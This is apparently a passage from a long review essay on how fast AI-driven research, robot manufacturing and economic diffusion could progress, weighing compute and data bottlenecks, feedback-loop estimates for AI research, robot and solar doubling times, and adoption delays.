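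Davidson thinks the true elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of chips would barely slow the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. His case rests partly on his judgement that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, which he bases on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could have a different intuition.

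### Improvements that need larger training runs

Another compute problem is that some improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company has more chips. In this case, automated researchers might discover much better algorithms that nobody has the hardware to use.

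Forethought, which otherwise defends the possibility of a software explosion, grants that the need for growing training compute could very plausibly block one. If algorithms would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, the return to research is also only half as large as past data suggest. Suppose the data suggest that each doubling of research effort brings 1.4 doublings of software efficiency, which is enough for an explosion. The actual return would then be 0.7 doublings, which is too low for one.

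Algorithms might still improve with a fixed number of chips. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning larger ones. Researchers who knew they would never get more chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Research would have to change direction, and nobody knows how much improvement it would find.

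### Practice that a data centre cannot supply

Even with ample computing power, a model needs data to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems will take over AI research, but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an isolated AI that improves itself against tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the abilities they are meant to measure.

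Reed observes that models become good at whatever they can practise. They are strong at programming because the internet is full of programs, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material with training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but is not great at playing it.

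Reed argues that even if better algorithms learn from less data, they won't help when the relevant data don't exist, which he suspects is the case for most tasks. For instance, an AI company has no records showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Its AI systems couldn't safely invent the missing data either, because an AI that does not understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation of the task is any good. Reed cites a finding that, on a popular programming test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders had passed.

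His last step is more speculative. Some information comes into existence only when people make choices, such as whether to buy a product at a certain price. No simulator, however intelligent, can extract it beforehand. So AI companies would have to deploy their systems in the economy and learn from the results, which takes calendar time.

This argument is about how far improvement spreads, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility in their equations. They separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones hardly improve. AI might then soon be far better than people at designing AI and still be a poor manager. Superintelligence would not have arrived, because it has to excel in virtually all domains, so the take-off time T would be longer than the speed of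 AI research suggests.

Reed has since extended the objection to AI research itself. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he lists skills that take experience to learn, including judging which research directions are worth pursuing and running huge computer clusters. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, AI companies would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and the delays would add up to several years.

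Some people who sell training data agree that there is a problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments in which models practise tasks and receive automatic scores. He told Transformer that a shortage of experts limits how fast his company can work. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, it needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, so a lack of money is probably not holding them back.

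### Forethought's reply on data

Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there are billions of lines of code to learn from but few records of good research judgement. This would change H, the date when machines match people, rather than T. Its reply is about what happens after H.

The central claim is that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games. Today's language models use the transformer, a network design that engineers developed for text but that also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people also use it to learn string theory. Forethought expects that an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does would work on most jobs,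 even if automated researchers developed it on digital tasks.

The algorithm would still need some examples. Forethought suggests that a thousand people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would yield more than 300 years of experience per job. This is a fair answer to the claim that the data do not exist, at least for work whose results show quickly. It is a poor answer for work such as planning factories, because the recordings would end years before anyone knew how the factories turned out.

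Reed had anticipated the appeal to better learning algorithms. He asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two algorithms learns better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as online games, accounting software and awkward government computer systems, on the grounds that an algorithm that copes with those will probably cope with another unfamiliar task. The plan is reasonable, but it assumes that digital tasks differ from one another about as much as they differ from non-digital ones.

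Reed's objection seems weaker for AI research than for business or war, because an AI company can test new methods in the real setting in-house. It can train a model with a new method and find out within days or weeks whether the model improved, without involving customers. Research judgement is harder to practise, because it may take a year to find out that a choice of direction was bad.

Forethought expects two other slowdowns during an explosion:

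- Today's companies improve their data by collecting better examples of human work. Once AI is better than the best people, there are no better human examples, and AI systems have to create their own through long and expensive thinking.
- AI systems understand current methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When they invent a new method, nobody has written about it yet. They may be less capable with their own inventions than with the ones they inherited, until they have produced enough practice material.

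Forethought argues that limits on computing power and data wouldn't stop the acceleration, because they would slow every later step in the same proportion. Suppose that going from human-level AI to a somewhat superhuman system would otherwise take four months, and reaching superintelligence would take one more. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the first lasts six months and the second about six weeks, so the second is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

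The argument works only if the handicap stays about the same. If the first step took 50 per cent longer but the second took six times as long, both would last six months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, mainly that human examples run out only once. But as AI systems move further from anything people have done, they may find it harder to check their own work, and then the handicap would grow.

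### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI research has already reached the point where progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, which does not require capability to become infinite.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of software on AI > 1

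One estimate is that software efficiency triples every year. Research effort, which includes both people and computing power, has also grown about threefold a year. On these figures, each doubling of effort has come with one doubling of efficiency, so the return to research is 1.

For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score. The relation between scores and training compute implies that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

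One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort so that efficiency can double again, which means roughly 15 per cent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the size of the effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, but reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that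 the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

On these numbers, each doubling of efficiency leads to about 0.56 of another doubling, which leads to 0.32 of another, and so on. One doubling from additional people and chips therefore grows to 1 + 0.56 + 0.32 + …, or about 2.3 doublings in the long run. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can thus more than double the progress people make through their own efforts, which helps to explain METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. The two results are compatible because a company can progress twice as fast as before and still slow down once it stops buying chips.

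The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. It rests on employees' reports about themselves, and METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. The fourfold gain also applies to people's tasks, but research needs computing power as well. If staff account for a third of the cost of research, as one estimate for training models suggests, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

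But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have brought a gain of about 19 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold yearly progress. With that estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their own figure of 9 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster now than the threefold rate they assume, which would push the threshold up again. "Not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but these inputs are too rough to rule out that the loop is already above the threshold.

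### What the other measures show

Most of the remaining evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The table lists the main figures and who produced them.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of their speed-up | about 4-fold | Anthropic | people judge their own productivity badly |
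| Technical workers' estimate of theirs | 1.4 to 2-fold | METR | the same |
| Code added per engineer per day | about 8-fold rise from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | more code is not the same as more progress |
| AI against people in choosing what to do next in research | AI better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic | the company judged its own product |
| Share of research computing power that runs AI programmers | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI | measures spending, not results |
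| Length of task an AI can complete | at least 16 hours | METR | at the upper limit of the test |
| Epoch index | 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 | Epoch AI | includes the effect of larger training runs |

METR's time horizon would be the natural way to check for an acceleration, since it does not rely on a company's own claims. But Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the range METR could measure with its existing tasks, and the resulting lower limit of 16 hours is consistent with either steady progress or a sudden jump.

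The Epoch index has no such ceiling at present, but it rises with both software efficiency and training compute. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a yearly tripling of software efficiency adds about 7 points a year, and training compute, which has grown 4 to 5-fold a year since 2010, adds another 9 to 10. More than half of the index's expected rise would therefore come from larger training runs. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing would lose that share of the rise unless automated research made up for it.

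People may be the tightest limit for now. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that human review of code is its new bottleneck, and it thinks chips or energy are unlikely to cause a stall because it has seen no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence about chips, however. With an elasticity of 0.83, a hundred times the labour would make research six times as fast, and a company at that point would see strong growth and no sign of the ceiling ahead.

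METR has also tested how much progress extra spending on AI researchers buys. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train fastest. Each 1 per cent gain in speed costs roughly 2,500 dollars of human work. The AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but had almost stopped finding more by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Their budget included the chips for experiments, so more computing power would not obviously have helped. They seem to have run out of easy ideas. The result comes from a single run on one small problem, and better models may get further.

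Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a reason to be careful with all such trends. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. In his model, this number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

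The reproduction number does not include the amount of money or computing power. A company with a huge budget can progress very fast while its reproduction number is below 1, and a company just above 1 may at first look ordinary. The speed of progress alone therefore does not show whether it is self-amplifying. The length of a cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement's effect could grow only 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, even with unlimited research capacity.

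Burtsev also shows that a measurement at one company can miss part of the loop. Suppose there are two similar companies, and an improvement at either leads to further improvement 0.6 times as large through the company's own research, and another 0.5 times as large through ideas, software and staff that move to its rival. Neither company is above 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1.

### Observations that would settle the question

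Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company test the compute objection by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers, more chips or both. They admit that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

Doubling the labour may be too small a change to give a clear answer. In the formula with equal weights, twice the labour on the same chips raises output 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2. Research results are so uneven that a company could easily miss the difference. With ten times the labour, output rises 1.8-fold or 4.3-fold. No company could hire ten times as many good researchers for an experiment, but it could run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher while keeping the chips for experiments fixed. If output less than doubled,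 computing power would already be a severe bottleneck. Sceptics would have to explain a fourfold rise by showing why the next tenfold increase in labour should be so much less useful.

Slower growth in chip supplies would provide a second, unplanned test. If software efficiency kept rising at its old pace while training runs stayed the same size, the worry about improvements that work only in larger models would be much weaker. A fall to half the old pace would support that worry.

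The test for data is whether a system trained only on digital work can learn an unfamiliar job from about as many examples as a human beginner needs. The job should be one its developers did not have in mind, and employers or customers should judge the results, because Reed complains that AI companies choose their own tests.

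## How fast robots, factories and power plants could multiply

Even with a perfect design for a carbon-capture plant, a superintelligence would need someone to build it. Making a new drug also requires factories, and making more chips requires chip plants and power stations. Construction time is part of E in the inequality H + T + E < D, and faster thinking alone does little to shorten it. Defenders of a fast transformation reply that AI-controlled machines could do the construction, and could start by making more machines.

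*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for a process in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which then do the same. Forethought published it as a rough research note, and Davidson and Hadshar stress that they are not very confident in its methods.

### Why physical growth starts later

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. AI can learn office work from documents and screen recordings, but data on manual work is expensive to collect. AI algorithms also double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take one to four years. Finally, a company can run millions of copies of a powerful model once it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

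Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches and advises them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and another twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, or about tenfold altogether. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

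The threefold gain looks high. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, examined a similar gap in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026). In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of such gaps comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. That leaves a gain of about 17 per cent, which would reduce the tenfold gain to a little under fivefold.

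In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A group of factories must together be able to make every part of every machine they use, but no single robot has to copy itself. Growth then no longer depends on the number of people.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Shrinking machines can speed up production. If a robot arm and everything it handles shrink to a tenth of their length and the arm moves at the same speed, each movement takes a tenth of the time, so the arm handles its own weight in material ten times as fast. A reader of Binder's series calculated that an economy with everything at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, though he noted that ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule.

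### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double in number if AI could control them perfectly but the hardware were no better than today's. In one method, they compare the value of what factories make in a year with the value of the factories themselves. For example, a factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion worth of new factories a year can double in a year.

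Citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, they write that American manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions, because the American economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing accounted for roughly a tenth of it. The error does not affect the ratio of capital to output, which gives a doubling time of about two years. They argue that robots would work day and night and that AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which lowers their estimate to a year or less.

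This method assumes that any factory can make more factories, but many, such as food factories, cannot. Manufacturers also buy electricity, metal ore and transport from other industries, whose equipment would have to double too. Some of what manufacturers produce only replaces worn-out machines. However, Davidson and Hadshar also leave out compound growth, which would shorten the doubling time. If factories reinvest continuously, the same figures give 1.4 years instead of 2.1.

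Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own replacement:

doubling time ≈ cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour does work worth 240,000 dollars a year. If it costs 100,000 dollars to make, it pays for itself in five months. (The source's summary table prints this ratio of cost to annual value upside down.)

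Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that five months is too short a doubling time for robots. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the manufacturer has to recover the cost of the new factories in one year, so this part of the price rises tenfold. Factories also take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require finishing them in weeks. Allowing for this gives a doubling time of one to two years. Free AI labour in design and management might halve that.

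Payback times depend heavily on the assumed price of a robot. An earlier Forethought paper put the payback at just under six months, while *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes a robot costs 30,000 dollars and calculates a payback of six weeks. These calculations also value the robot's work at today's wages, but once there are a billion robots, nobody will pay 240,000 dollars a year for the work of one more.

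Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in their main text, but their appendix concludes with "on the order of a few years". They point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, without advanced AI. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double.

### Ten doublings

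A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or ten years at one year per doubling. But manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of making robots also halves their doubling time. In other industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and in the economy as a whole after about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable figures for robots, but guess one to five doublings.

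| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| it never halves | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, the next three three months each, and the tenth about six weeks. More than half of the 5.4 years therefore passes before there are even ten times as many robots. The acceleration would greatly shorten the wait if a problem needed a thousand times as many robots, but if it needed only eight times as many, getting them would still take three years.

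Davidson and Hadshar take their upper limit on speed from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Forethought's earlier paper adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and argues that industry might do better than living things because evolution cannot build something useful if the steps towards it are harmful in the short term.

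Rats show that a complicated machine with a brain can copy itself in weeks, but they rely on food made by other organisms. To copy itself that fast, a robot would need a supply of motors and chips, which something else would have to make from rock.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth would run out of energy for robots before the doubling time got so short. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each use as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. If the cost trends continued that far, the final doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. No factory can build another in less than a second, so the trend must break down at some unknown point along the way.

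### A whole economy that copies itself

Binder tried to avoid the problem of the cheese factory in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) by using official tables of what each of about 400 American industries buys from every other. Machine-tool makers buy steel, for example, and steelmakers buy electricity and machine tools. These tables let him calculate how fast the economy would grow if robots and computers did all the work and the industries reinvested everything they made, in the best proportions for growth.

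Assuming 2017 production methods and allowing for construction delays and harder mining, he got a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories ran at the rate they could sustain in an emergency, or nine months if every plant ran nonstop. The price of robots hardly affected the result, even at ten times what he assumed. A robot may repay its cost in six weeks, but the machines, metals and energy needed to make more robots take much longer to multiply.

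In Part 3, he let industries change their methods to suit cheap robot labour. They could do without offices and drivers' cabs, and build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because there is little benefit in a machine lasting thirty years when the economy will be far larger in five. His central estimate fell to between four and eight months.

Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with a simple equation:

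g = k × e^(−gL)

Here g is the growth rate, k is how much new capital each unit of capital produces in a year, and L is the delay before new capital starts working. Builders use materials gradually, so a factory that takes a year to build has an average delay of about six months. The table shows how a delay of that length affects the growth rate.

| New capital per unit of capital per year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
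|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

With the delay, making the machines a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time only eightfold. This makes the calendar-time objection more precise. Better designs raise k, but an economy can double in days only if it also builds its factories in days.

Yearly doubling would also have to wait until the economy had built up its heavy industry, because today's economy produces many haircuts and sofas but few machine tools. In Binder's model, electricity output takes about four years to double and another two years to double again. If each later doubling takes one year, a thousandfold increase takes 14 years. Binder finds that, with today's production costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels for electricity would need closer to two years per doubling, which raises the total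 to about 22 years. Neither total includes the effects of new technology, which Binder expects to transform production within a few doublings.

The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone may not. This partly supports Kelly's complaint about thinkism, since the large effect comes from machines that make things.

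A reader of Forethought's post about an interview with Binder objected that he shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems right, since his tables show how fast industries could expand if their owners reinvested nearly everything, but not whether the owners would want to. Binder replies to such doubts that competition between countries and companies would push owners to do so. He calculates that output would double every 20 months even if they reinvested only half.

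### Cotra's forecast and Epoch's proposal

Some forecasts go well beyond multiplying today's factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilisation of superhuman AI agents to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research. But Cotra's argument also assumes that the main obstacle to such technologies is a shortage of brilliant workers, and Epoch AI replies that almost nobody has worked out how hard these technologies are to develop.

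It proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it exactly.
2. State what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

A rough calculation for Cotra's spacecraft shows why the definition matters. Accelerating one tonne to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes at least 116 exajoules, or about ten weeks of the world's energy use, even with a perfect engine. A one-gram probe needs a millionth of that, which a large power station can supply in a day and a half. With today's energy supply, getting a one-tonne spacecraft to that speed within two years is close to impossible, but energy would not be the obstacle for a tiny probe.

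Epoch AI defends this kind of work by citing two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits it picked these cases because they worked. The two cases also support the critics in one respect, because both ideas were correct but still took decades to carry out.

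Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests calculating what a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could do. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still find another way, so the method can confirm a fast forecast more easily than it can refute one.

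### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Epoch AI knew of only one public study that comes close to its proposal, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026). Binder asked how quickly an energy system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it produces enough energy to make another panel in ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than the number of panels can.

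Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots roll out over the ground and staple down. The films contain two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs sunlight well even when very thin. Aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 kilometres, and batteries made from iron ore store it overnight.

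He then added the costs and delays one after another. For the version with batteries and 1,000-kilometre cables, the results are:

| What the calculation includes | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| the same, with time for processing the materials | 9 days |
| energy to make the system and its factories, without delays | 13 days |
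| energy for both, with processing and construction delays | 16 days |

The final figure ranges from 9 to 23 days across his four designs. Even if transport delayed every step in the supply chain by 12 days, the figure would still be about a month or less.

These figures are limits set by energy, and Binder does not claim the whole economy could double this fast. He thinks robots, vehicles and silicon chips may limit growth more because they need long supply chains and advanced factories, but he did not calculate by how much. Parts of the design are also untested. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year. Binder used Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of its factories, so independent engineers should check both.

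The study also omits Epoch AI's third step, which is more important for the timing. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" and calculates how fast the finished system could multiply, but he does not estimate how long AI would take to develop perovskite films that survive a year of rain. Testing whether the films last that long takes about a year, unless someone finds a reliable way to age them faster.

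Materials would not stop the early doublings. Forethought estimated that covering the Earth with ordinary solar plants would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, several times as much as geologists think people could ever mine. Binder's thin design uses less than a sixth as much copper per unit of power. Building enough of his panels to supply about five times today's world energy use would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, but seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks engineers could design panels without caesium.

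### How long construction takes now

The models assume that robots build factories in months, and some companies already build almost that fast. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. In 2024, xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, although it used an existing factory building and brought in mobile gas turbines for power.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
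| xAI's first Memphis data centre | 122 days |
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | 168 days |
| most factories | 1 to 2 years |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona, to volume production | about 3½ years |
| typical American power project, from grid request to operation | about 5 years |
| Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in Georgia | about 10 years |

The grid-connection figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and covers projects completed in 2023. Much of that time is spent waiting for studies and permits, which robots would not shorten. A chip plant takes a long time to get running for more physical reasons, because workers have to install and adjust thousands of delicate machines before enough of the chips work.

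By late 2025, demand for memory chips, data centres with electricity, and gas turbines was growing faster than suppliers could build. In October the memory manufacturer SK Hynix said customers had already bought its entire output for 2026. Its rival Micron announced in December that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers in order to supply data centres. In November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centres with electricity. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had by then sold nearly all the turbines it could make until 2028.

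Binder leaves such waiting lists out of his growth rates because they reflect the number of earlier orders rather than the time it takes to make a turbine. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing quickly for years. But an AI that arrived tomorrow would have to wait behind existing orders or outbid other customers, and outbidding them would not increase the number of turbines. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run.

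One reader of Binder's series argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more plants at once. His answer depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. He assumes that one server system costing 425,000 dollars can replace about 130 workers, or about 3,300 dollars per worker. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, which is within the range of estimates he cites, replacing each worker takes 330,000 dollars of computing equipment. At an average wage of 70,000 dollars, that takes nearly five years to pay back instead of a few weeks.

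### Robot hands and robot output

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better AI would not be enough, because robot hands are too weak and have too little sense of touch. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The Shadow hand, which its maker advertises as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can lift 4 kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors.

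Engineers are working on artificial skin and muscles, and AI could suggest better materials and layouts. But Inference Magazine doubts that a simulation could fully replace a month of hard use to test whether a sensor lasts. If a new robot hand needs ten such tests in a row, they take ten months, however quickly AI designs each version.

A reader replied that people can already steer remote-controlled robots well after a few hours of practice, and that he had seen one clean a messy house. A superintelligence should be at least as good at steering them. Binder makes a similar point about amputees who farm and weld with simple metal hooks. These examples show that clumsy hands can do a lot of useful work, but not that they can do it quickly. Davidson and Hadshar's five-month payback time assumes a robot that is twice as productive per hour as an average worker. If clumsy hands make the robot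 only a quarter as productive as assumed, the payback time rises to 20 months.

The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, hardly more than in 2021. The slow growth probably reflects weak demand more than a lack of factories, since engineers have to program most industrial robots for each task, which is very expensive. AI that could control any robot would remove that expense, and demand might then rise much faster than manufacturers could expand.

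Humanoid robots start from an even lower base, as manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 by the time Davidson and Hadshar wrote. Ten yearly doublings would bring the number to about 100 million. If each robot worked four times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of 400 million people, or roughly a ninth of today's workforce.

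## How long adoption, regulation and deliberate pauses take

A robot factory changes the economy only if somebody pays for it, permits it and buys what it makes. Software needs no construction, but people still have to use it. E, the time an effect takes once superintelligence exists, therefore includes the time needed for diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies.

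*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument that diffusion will take decades. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they expect its effects to depend on people and institutions, as those of electricity did. They say their argument holds even if AI research speeds up without limit, which makes it a calendar-time objection.

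### From a model to an effect

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps:

- **invention**, the development of new AI methods, such as large language models;
- **innovation**, the development of products that use those methods;
- **adoption**, the decision by a person or firm to use a product;
- **diffusion**, the wider process in which use spreads and firms, habits and laws change to suit it.

In a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used programming as an example, with language models as the invention and AI code editors as the innovation. Early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and eventually everyone might have custom software.

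Earlier steps also depend on later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that inventors need feedback from real use before they can improve their inventions much further. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades. Their makers could not safely speed this up by putting a million half-finished cars on the road.

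Safety concerns slow adoption even when the product exists. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to decide which defendants are likely to reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, made by the health software company Epic, was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

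Other delays come from organisations and the law. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each firm. Privacy rules limit what firms can share. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everybody can see the disadvantages.

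These delays have different causes, so a superintelligence would affect some more than others. Epic's tool failed because it was bad, and a much better AI would avoid that problem. But a hospital cannot tell a good tool from a bad one until somebody has tested it on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this second kind of delay in their guide, arguing that the obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI and that no improvement in its design can remove them.

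### How long electricity took

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share reached about half only around 1920. For nearly forty years, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics.

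Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had been designed for steam power. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine, so owners had to put their machines close to the shaft. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and they learned how to do all this by trial and error.

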